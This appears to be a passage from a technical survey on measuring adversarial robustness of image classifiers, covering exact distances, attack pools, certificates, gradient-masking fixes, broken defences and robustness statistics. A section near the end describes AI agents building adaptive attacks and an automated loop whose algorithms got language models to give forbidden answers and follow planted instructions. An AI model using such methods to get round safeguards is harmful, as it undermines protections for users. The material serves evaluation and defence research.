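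Exact distances can also show whether a defence moved the boundary or only hindered the attack. For the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean distance found by the attack from 0.042 to 0.18. The mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so most of the apparent gain was real. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the exact distance fell by an average of 12.8%.

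### A pool of attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, with 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each data set, they trained three network designs in three ways, which gave 18 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For every image, they kept the smallest L∞ distance found by random noise and six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

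They ran the pool with two groups of settings. The "strong" settings were chosen to find close adversarial examples, even if the search took longer. The "balanced" settings were faster and took about eight hours in total on one desktop computer. The attacks with strong settings and the exact solver together used about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

| Data | Settings | Mean excess over the exact distance | Within 1/255 of it | R² |
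|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Strong | 4.09% | 79.8% | 0.992 |
| MNIST | Balanced | 4.65% | 77.8% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 2.21% | 98.4% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Balanced | 2.04% | 98.7% | 0.998 |

The strong settings gained little over the balanced ones on MNIST and did slightly worse on CIFAR-10. They could do worse because the two sets of runs differed in other settings besides length.

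These gaps are smaller than the 12% that Carlini and colleagues found, possibly because the experiments differ. A pool of attacks can make up for one attack's mistakes. Marro and Lombardi also accepted any new label, so a poor result for a distant class did not widen the gap if the attack handled the nearest class well. Carlini and colleagues counted all nine target classes equally.

R² measures how well a straight line predicts one distance from the other, and 1 is a perfect fit. Values above 0.99 mean the pool's error was very regular. Marro and Lombardi suggest using this regularity to correct the attack's result. If a pool's distances are usually 4% too large, dividing 0.052 by 1.04 gives an estimate of 0.050. However, only the original 0.052 is a proven upper bound. If the pool found the exact minimum for that image, the true distance is 0.052 and the corrected value is too small.

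A few well-chosen attacks gave a bound nearly as predictable as the full pool's. On MNIST with the strong settings, a basic iterative gradient attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a third attack that follows the decision boundary together reached an R² of 0.988. Dropping the fast gradient sign method and random noise from the full pool changed R² by far less than 0.001.

The averages leave out every case in which MIPVerify didn't reach an exact answer. On average, these were 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases. If the solver failed mostly on inputs that are also hard for attacks, the true averages are higher. For the strong settings, the next table shows how much the averages would rise under two assumptions about the missing cases.

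| Assumed mean excess in the missing cases | Overall mean, MNIST | Overall mean, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 15.6% | 18.1% |

The experiment does not show which assumption is closer to the truth. In the searches by Carlini and colleagues, the unfinished cases clearly differed from the finished ones, which is a reason for caution. It would be better to report the interval from L to U for each unsolved input than to drop that input.

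It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger models. The networks had to be small enough for the exact solver, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 32% to 56% of unchanged images correctly. A tester with a large model can train a small network in the same way and measure the attack's gap on it. The tester can take a wide gap as a clear warning but only mild reassurance from a narrow one. Marro and Lombardi also published all their adversarial examples, exact and approximate, as the UG100 data set, so anyone can compare a new attack with the exact distances without running a solver.

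### When the interval stays wide

For most networks, the tester has only an attack and a fast certificate, and the interval between the upper bound U from the attack and the lower bound L from the certificate can be wide. Salman, Yang and colleagues measured this interval in L∞ on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They found U by bisecting with PGD and L by bisecting with certificates that replace each ReLU with linear constraints. On MNIST, U was 1.5 to 5 times L for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times L for networks trained to have good certificates. On CIFAR-10, U was 1.5 to 2 times L.

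If the upper bound is three times the lower bound, the attack may be exact and the certificate three times too small, or the certificate may be exact and the attack's bound three times too large. Both kinds of failure occur in the small examples above. For the network with two ReLUs, a witness at (0.51, 0) and a certificate without splitting give an interval from 0.33 to 0.51. The true distance is 0.5, so almost all of the gap comes from the certificate. In the three-class example, an attack that moves towards B gives U = 2, while a verifier can prove any radius up to the true distance of 1, so the whole gap comes from the attack.

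Salman and colleagues also tested whether a better certificate of the same kind would help. They solved a separate linear program for every neuron to find the tightest result possible when each ReLU is relaxed on its own. L rose only slightly, although this and their other experiments took more than 22 processor-years. Certificates of this type have a limit, which can be well below the true distance. Splitting ReLUs into cases is one way to exceed it. The experiment doesn't show how close PGD's bound was to the true distance.

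Exact answers can show whether the attack or the certificate is loose. Salman and colleagues had exact answers for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained for good certificates. The next table compares robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within the radius. The true share is at least the attack's estimate and at most the certificate's.

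| Radius | Found by PGD | Exact | Not ruled out by the best certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% |

The certificate gives a looser bound than the attack at radius 0.1, but the attack's is looser at radius 0.2 and above. Which one is looser depends on the radius, even for the same design, because the network was trained separately for each radius.

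With ordinary training, the exact solver could not settle every image for the same design within an hour each. At radius 0.03, PGD found errors on 20.37% of the images. The solver confirmed errors on 20.43% and could show only that the true error rate was at most 48.67%. The best certificate gave an upper bound of 65.70%, which was certainly loose, because the solver proved at least another 17% of all images safe. PGD may have been nearly exact, or it may have missed errors on more than a quarter of the images.

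Comparisons with exact distances suggest that, on small networks, the gap between the bounds comes more often from the certificate than from the attack. The certified lower bounds of Weng and colleagues were a third to a half of the exact distance, while the upper bounds from Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks were only 2% to 5% above it. When an input's exact distance is unknown, the tester should report both the lower bound L and the upper bound U.

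### An error bound near the boundary

Brau and colleagues tried to get a lower bound from the attack. For each class other than the predicted one, they compute the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits once, at the original input, and search along that direction for the point where the logits are equal. The shortest of these distances, t, estimates the distance to the boundary. The method takes one gradient and about 17 forward passes per class.

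Close to a smooth boundary, the gradient at x points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary there is almost flat. The line therefore can't travel much farther than necessary. Brau and colleagues prove that for any factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input closer to the boundary than σ satisfies

t/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t.

They recommend ρ ≈ 1.46, which gives the largest σ that their formulas can guarantee. With this ρ and t = 0.30, the distance would lie between 0.205 and 0.30.

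The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The logit difference is infinitely differentiable.
- Its gradient is never zero on the boundary.
- It is positive everywhere outside some large ball, so the boundary stays within a bounded region.
- The norm is Euclidean, and pixel values have no limits.

Brau and colleagues acknowledge that the first three properties don't hold in general. They argue that a function with these properties can match the network on the inputs that matter in practice. Applying the theorem to a ReLU network depends on that argument, because the network isn't differentiable where its units switch on or off.

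The larger obstacle is that σ depends on how quickly the gradient changes near the whole boundary, and nobody can compute σ for a realistic network. If a tester knew σ, a witness closer than σ would be enough to show that the theorem applies. Brau and colleagues estimated σ from test images as the smallest distance at which t exceeded ρ times the true distance. For ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimate was 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

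These estimates were slightly too optimistic. Across four data sets, 3,282 test images lay within the estimated σ, and for 8 of them a known adversarial example was no farther away than t/ρ, so the supposed lower bound was wrong. There may be more such cases, because Brau and colleagues used the shortest distance found by three attacks as the "true" distance, and the actual minimum could be smaller. The value t/ρ is a quick way to choose which inputs to run a verifier on, but only a bound proved by the verifier should count as L.

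## When the search fails although adversarial examples exist

A search can miss existing adversarial examples for three reasons. The attack may have a bug or run for too few steps. The model may mask its gradients, so that a gradient attack has no useful direction to follow. Or the adversarial region may be so small that even a correctly implemented attack with good gradients misses it. Careful testing can deal with bugs and masking, but finding a tiny region may require a verifier.

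### Faulty and weak attacks

The attack code is the first thing to check, because one library's version of an attack can be far weaker than another's, as happened with APGD. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also found implementations that crash because of faulty initialisation or label numbering. If a test script counts a crash as a failed attack, the model looks more robust than it is.

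A bug of this kind explained the results of SABRE, a defence from 2024 that filters each input before classifying it. The original paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the test code had replaced the filter's gradient with a crude estimate, even though the real gradient was available and worked well. Changing one line to restore the real gradient lowered accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy to below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 lowered it to 0%.

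An attack can also be weak because it maximises the wrong quantity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the logits shift unusually. PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces examples abnormally close to the boundary, so the detector catches both. More PGD steps would only raise the confidence further. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits. This always fooled the classifier. The detector's inventors had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but a version with one type of noise caught only 17% of the new examples. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

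### How a model loses its gradients, and the repairs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a defence can mask its gradients, each of which requires a different fix to the search.

**Saturated losses.** If a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this for two-class models trained on voting data, which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The fix is a loss that doesn't saturate. The paper uses a difference-of-logits ratio, modified because the usual version needs a third logit, which a two-class model lacks. Mathematically redundant steps can also cause numerical problems. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined computed log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the gradients unstable in floating point, and removing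 that step broke the defence.

**Non-differentiable steps.** Suppose the classifier in the three-class example, with logits A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4, first rounds both coordinates to the nearest multiple of 0.5. The logits are now constant on small squares, so the gradient at the origin is zero, and PGD stays there at every radius and finds no label change. Rounding raises the true distance only slightly, from 1 to 1.25, because x2 must now exceed 1.25 to round above 1 and let class C win.

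Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), by Athalye and colleagues, runs the real model in the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If the step g returns nearly the same input that it receives, the substitute can be the identity:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the example, C's logit regains its slope of 4. A run aimed at C with steps of 0.5 moves through (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.5), where the label changes. Bisecting back towards the origin then gives a bound close to 1.25. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate.

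The substitute has to resemble the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the identity function works well as a substitute for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which change a clean image very little, but much less well for diffusion-based purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially. A trained substitute can help when the identity is too crude. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a classifier behind a learned compression model kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with the true gradients, 10.94% under BPDA with a simple substitute, and 0.98% under BPDA with a neural network as the substitute.

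A search can also fail because the gradient points the wrong way. After the SABRE defense was first broken, a revised version added a "differentiable" rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so gradient attacks moved away from the adversarial examples. Against a later version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini negated the step size, accuracy fell to 4%.

**Randomness.** If a model draws new random numbers on every run, a single backward pass gives a noisy gradient. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages n of them at every step:

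g = (1/n) · Σ ∇L(x; rᵢ),

where each rᵢ is a fresh draw of the model's random numbers. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose a coordinate's true slope is 1 and the model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. One pass gets the sign right only 54% of the time, 100 passes get it right 84% of the time and 400 passes 98%.

Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that switches off units at random. Its inventors had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L∞ radius of 0.031.

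Fixing the random numbers is easier than averaging over them, but it tests a different classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the diffusion purifier DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, but a later test with controlled randomness found 16.8%. The lower figure doesn't apply to the model that draws new random numbers on each run, because an adversarial example that works for one set may fail for another.

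Averaging can also help with a deterministic model whose loss is very jagged. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to the input switch units on and off. Its inventors designed it this way to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. After 100 such steps, or two million gradients per image, the accuracy of an adversarially trained version was 0.16%, compared with the reported 50.0%.

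### Warning signs

Most of these signs come from a list by Athalye and colleagues. The signs show that an attack has missed adversarial examples, but seldom show why.

| Observation | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is getting stuck or has bad settings | Whether the model or the attack is at fault |
| A gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack | The gradient attack missed adversarial examples that exist | Whether the gradients are useless, or the other attack only had more queries or a better loss |
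| The attack fails at a radius where success must be possible | The attack doesn't work properly | Why it fails, and how robust the model is at smaller radii |
| More steps change nothing | The search has settled or cannot move | Which of the two has happened |

SABRE's evaluation showed several of these signs. The paper reported higher accuracy after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of the fast gradient sign method. In an experiment on speech commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The paper also reported about 93% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.5. At that radius, every image can be changed to the same plain grey, which gets only one label, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. This is the firmest of the signs because it proves that the attack failed.

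Gradient-free attacks can reveal that another search has missed adversarial examples. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compared several defences that adapt while the model is running. Square Attack did better than AutoAttack's full sequence against one of them, and RayS did better against another. Adversarial examples copied from another model can reveal the same problem. Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, was combined with adversarial training and kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' own white-box attack. Examples made for a different model reduced this to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well.

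Random sampling needs more care if the model itself is random, because repeated tries can eventually produce an error without any perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations on a defence that uses generative models, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. The defence also misclassified unchanged images in 5% to 10% of runs, so the drop was not reliable evidence of masking, although it looked like it at first.

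Testers disagree about what it means when accuracy levels off with more steps. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* treats it as evidence that the gradients are useful, which is reasonable if the loss rose before levelling off. But in the rounded three-class example, PGD gives the same result after 10 steps and after 10,000 because it never leaves the origin. The tester should therefore record the loss and the size of the gradient during the run, and try other starting points. On k-Winners-Take-All, the loss swung up and down for 400 steps, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

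A model may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network.

### Two rounds of broken defences

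In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference. The papers claimed, without proof, that these defences resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and BPDA, EOT and related methods broke six of those completely and the other partly. The table lists four of the six.

| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
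|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as random patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random rescaling had dismissed an attack that averaged over many random choices as computationally impossible. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it.

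An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that standard attacks are not enough because researchers tuned them on existing defences, so they may work badly on a new one. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen they chose from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, without needing new techniques. Many of the original testers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one.

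According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands attack in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

### A defence broken in 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024) proposed a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, using several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax normalises the scores and, for each class, keeps the third-highest score across the layers. The paper reported accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, without adversarial training. It also showed that an unlimited attack starting from a blank image produced something resembling the target class. This often happens with robust models, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

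In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the attack itself. They replaced the model's last layer and retrained it so that every input was guaranteed to have a nearby example with another label. A sound attack should always find one, but the original attack did so for only 60% of the inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues devised this test in 2022. It is more informative than most warning signs because the tester knows in advance that an adversarial example exists.

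Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. They ran it on 100 images from each data set, using models they had trained with the inventors' public code.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
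| + more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search, then testing the resulting examples on the full defence. If CrossMax had made the model robust, examples made without it should have failed against the full defence. Averaging more gradients per step helped up to about 100, with no consistent improvement beyond that.

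The first version of this break was wrong because its code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image. The total perturbation could therefore be ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. In the corrected version, one script saves the perturbed images and another checks them against the original data and model.

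*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher accuracy for a newer randomised defence, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. It used AutoAttack's version for random models, averaging 20 gradients at each step. The earlier defence also withstood AutoAttack before its accuracy fell sharply, so the new figure needs testing with more averaging and with an attack designed for this defence.

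### AI agents that build adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own adjustments. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a partial counterexample, a program that searches over combinations of known attack components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others its attacks were about as strong or stronger.

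*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can carry out the whole attack, starting from a defence's source code. It includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code, a radius and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half. A program can check this by running the defence on the returned images.

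The best agent on the real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified ones, while an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18. The agents worked in four stages, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the real code:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
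| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was in ordinary software work. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Gradient masking caused trouble later. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that only summed the input pixels. This gradient was nonzero but gave no useful direction. When masked gradients stopped an iterative attack, the agent never found the right fix.

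These results come from models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested attacks on language models, building on their own earlier results without human help. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods at getting models to give forbidden answers and follow planted instructions. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should be tested against such an automated search. The same loop could be used on image classifiers, where running the model shows whether an attack worked, but the experiments covered only language models.

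### Regions too small to hit

Even with correct code and useful gradients, an attack can miss an adversarial example if few paths lead to it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created such cases on purpose to test verifiers. They trained 26 small two-class networks on random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values and planted ten adversarial examples in each:

1. For each chosen input, pick a random point near the edge of its L∞ ball and assign it the wrong label.
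2. Train the network until the wrong class leads at that point by a margin of 0.01, then stop pushing.
3. At the same time, run PGD in the ball and train the network to give the right label to the points it finds. Keep the perturbations from the last 300 rounds so that corrected errors don't return.
4. After 5,000 rounds, attack the network with stronger settings and discard the inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example.

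The second and third steps conflict, because one creates an error in the ball while the other removes errors from it. The small margin makes the misclassified region hard to find. In tests on four configurations, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted examples stayed hidden with this margin, compared with an average of at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when training used only the latest round's perturbations.

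AutoAttack and PGD both failed to find 206 of the 260 planted examples, even though PGD used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or five million steps per input. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 failures put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance that a restart succeeds, which is compatible with the existence of all 206 missed examples.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lay from the correctly classified region in two of the networks. The mean L∞ distance was 0.00026 in the first, with balls of radius 0.5, and 0.00073 in the second, with balls of radius 0.2. These distances were found with PGD, so the true ones may be smaller. The first network has 25 inputs. If a wrong region there were a cube reaching 0.00026 from its centre along each input dimension, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the ball. This is only an illustration, because the real regions may extend much farther in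 some directions.

The 206 examples prove that a very thorough search can miss an adversarial example. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, because the networks are tiny, and Zhou and colleagues trained them to hide adversarial examples and then discarded the examples that attacks could find. On ordinary small networks where exact solvers finished, pools of attacks usually came close to the true distance, which suggests that hidden regions are uncommon there.

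A verifier can find some adversarial examples that the attacks missed. On the two networks with sigmoid units, which use a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for an average of 65% of the planted instances when it divided the input region into smaller boxes, but found none when it split the units into cases instead.

Other runs exposed bugs in the verifiers. On two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, wrongly reported all ten planted cases as safe when they split units. Both use a library that assumed the distance between neighbouring patches always equals the width of a patch. That wasn't true in these networks, so the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers used the planted examples to fix the error.

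The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of 30 planted cases on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Verifiers can also check their own calculations for such errors. Ladner and colleagues describe one 2026 competitor, ACT, that runs the network on sampled inputs and checks the results against its computed bounds. This needs no planted example, but it catches a mistake only if a sampled result falls outside the bounds.

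## From single inputs to a statement about a model

Anyone choosing a classifier needs to know how it does on inputs in general, not on one image. To estimate this, a tester attacks a sample of test inputs and counts how many keep their correct label at each radius.

### The robustness curve

A model's robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within r. Plotting this share against r gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises as r grows.

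For large networks the true curve is unknown, so testers plot an empirical curve that shows the share of inputs for which they have found no adversarial example within r. An input that the model already misclassifies has distance 0. If the search fails on an input, it gives no upper bound on that input's distance, so the found distance is infinite.

Suppose a tester attacks five inputs and someone else knows the true distances, each of which is the size of an actual adversarial example:

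| Input | Found distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 (search failed) | infinite | 0.12 |

Counting the inputs that survive at each radius gives the two curves:

| Radius | Empirical curve | True curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 20% |
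| 0.12 | 20% | 0% |

The empirical curve lies on or above the true curve at every radius r. An input is excluded from the empirical curve only when the tester has found an adversarial example within r, and that example also excludes it from the true curve. The curves can agree at a radius even when some of the bounds are too large. At 0.05, both curves are at 40%, although the bound for input 3 is larger than its true distance.

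A minimum-norm attack gives the whole empirical curve after one search per input, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each radius.

### Why the median is safer than the mean

The median found distance in the example is 0.05, the radius at which the empirical curve drops below 50%. It is an upper bound on the true median, 0.03, because replacing each distance with a larger one can't lower the middle value. The failed search on input 5 doesn't affect this, because we can compute the median by placing that input at the top of the list without knowing its distance.

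The mean of the five found distances is infinite because the attack failed on input 5. Leaving out that input gives a mean of 0.0375, which is not an upper bound on the true mean of 0.05. If the attack had also failed on input 4, the mean of the remaining three would be 0.023, so a worse attack would seem to find smaller perturbations. The median of all five distances would still be 0.05.

The tester can also give failed searches the largest possible distance, which is 1 for L∞ changes to pixels between 0 and 1. The mean is then 0.23, which is more than four times the true mean but still a valid upper bound if input 5 has any adversarial example. The median becomes infinite once more than half of the searches fail, but the tester can still report the part of the curve above 50%.

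### Sampling error and search error

If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs survive an attack, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. Another sample would give a slightly different number. The standard error of a share p measured on n inputs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 · 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.0155,

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs the interval shrinks to about ±1 point, and with 100 it widens to almost ±10.

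This interval accounts only for sampling error. If the attack misses adversarial examples for 5% of all inputs, the measured accuracy is 5 points too high on average, however many inputs the tester adds. Sampling error can raise or lower the measured accuracy, but missed adversarial examples can only raise it, so the lower end of the interval, 57%, is not a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. A one-sided upper limit is still valid, and it puts robust accuracy on new inputs from the same source at no more than about 62.5%, with 95% confidence.

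Two models should be attacked on the same inputs, because the difference between them is then less noisy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, 40 survive the attack only on model A and 20 only on model B. A's survival rate is 2 points higher, with a sampling error of about ±1.5 points. If each model had been attacked on its own sample of the same size, with about 60% surviving, the error in the difference would be about ±4.3 points, and a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

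### How distances vary between inputs

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured these distances with a verifier instead of an attack. They took 12 ordinary fully connected MNIST networks and the first 100 training and 100 test images, leaving out images that a network misclassified. For each image, they looked for the largest L∞ radius they could prove safe, choosing from 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399. Running two radii at once cut the average search from 2.7 hours to 1.9, because a proof at the larger radius makes checking the smaller one unnecessary.

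The distances varied widely within each network. In one network, the average proved radius on training images was 0.071 and the smallest was 0.001. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. Under such a distribution, most distances are fairly small and a few are much larger.

This pattern would let a tester estimate the whole curve from a few dozen images if it were reliable, but the evidence for it is weak. A test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures, and with 400 images from five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal shape. Bosman and colleagues attribute the rejection to a test that is too strict for large samples of rounded values, and the fitted curves do look close. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit the pattern even with the smaller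 samples.

No network showed a significant difference between training and test images. But the average proved radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. All 12 networks were evaluated on nearly the same images, so those 100 test images may simply have been harder.

An image that is easy to attack on one network is often easy to attack on another. The rank correlation between the distances measured on two networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Distances measured on one network are therefore a poor substitute for attacking another.

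Leaving out misclassified images can change a comparison between networks. For one network design, the average proved radius on correctly classified test images was 0.223 after training with one-step attacks and 0.290 after training with PGD. But the PGD-trained network classified only 77 of the 100 images correctly, while the other classified all 100 correctly. If misclassified images are counted as zero, both networks average 0.223.

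Less is known about harder datasets. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not determine whether an adversarial example existed within a single chosen radius for 30% to 62% of the test images, depending on the training method.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

Two robustness curves can cross, so the more robust model at one radius may be the less robust one at another. Two of the MNIST networks show this with proved distances:

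| L∞ radius | Network "net" | Network "relu_4_1024" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

The percentages cover only correctly classified training images. Time-outs and other errors widened the interval around the true distance in only 61 of 2,301 cases across all 12 networks, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The ranking of larger models also changes with the radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten Euclidean radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet in L∞, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may be noise, because each ranking used 1,000 images and many models score within a few points of each other at very small or very large radii.

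Other reversals are harder to dismiss. At the standard Euclidean radius of 0.5, one model trained against L∞ changes alone kept 70.3% accuracy under a 12,000-query combination of attacks, while a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together kept 58.9%. At larger radii, the jointly trained model was more accurate.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks models without requiring a choice of radius. It divides the area under a model's empirical curve by the area for a hypothetical model whose distance on each input is the largest found for any model in the comparison. The model trained against all three norms leads by 60.4% to 59.5% on this index, although it was 11 points behind at radius 0.5.

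However, a single index does not show the crossing. Suppose the found distances for two inputs are 1 and 3 on model A, and 2 and 2 on model B. The imaginary model has distances 2 and 3, so A and B both score 4/5, or 80%. At radius 1.5, both of B's distances exceed the radius, but only one of A's does. At radius 2.5, one of A's distances still exceeds the radius, but neither of B's does. B is the better choice for someone who expects changes of up to 1.5, even though the two models have the same index.

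The choice of norm matters even more. These are the robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models after 12,000 queries:

| Trained against | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The models in the top two rows are both ResNet-18s, but the L∞-trained one scores 13 points higher than the other in L∞ and 39 points lower in L1.

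### When one model is provably more robust

Under their early-rejection rule, Scionis and colleagues drop a new model if its 4,000-query curve lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve. In their L∞ example, the new model kept 36.0% accuracy at radius 8/255 and the established model kept 66.7%. They conclude that the new model is less robust at every perturbation size.

But both figures are upper bounds, so proving the models' ranking even at this one radius requires a certified lower bound above 36.0% for the established model.

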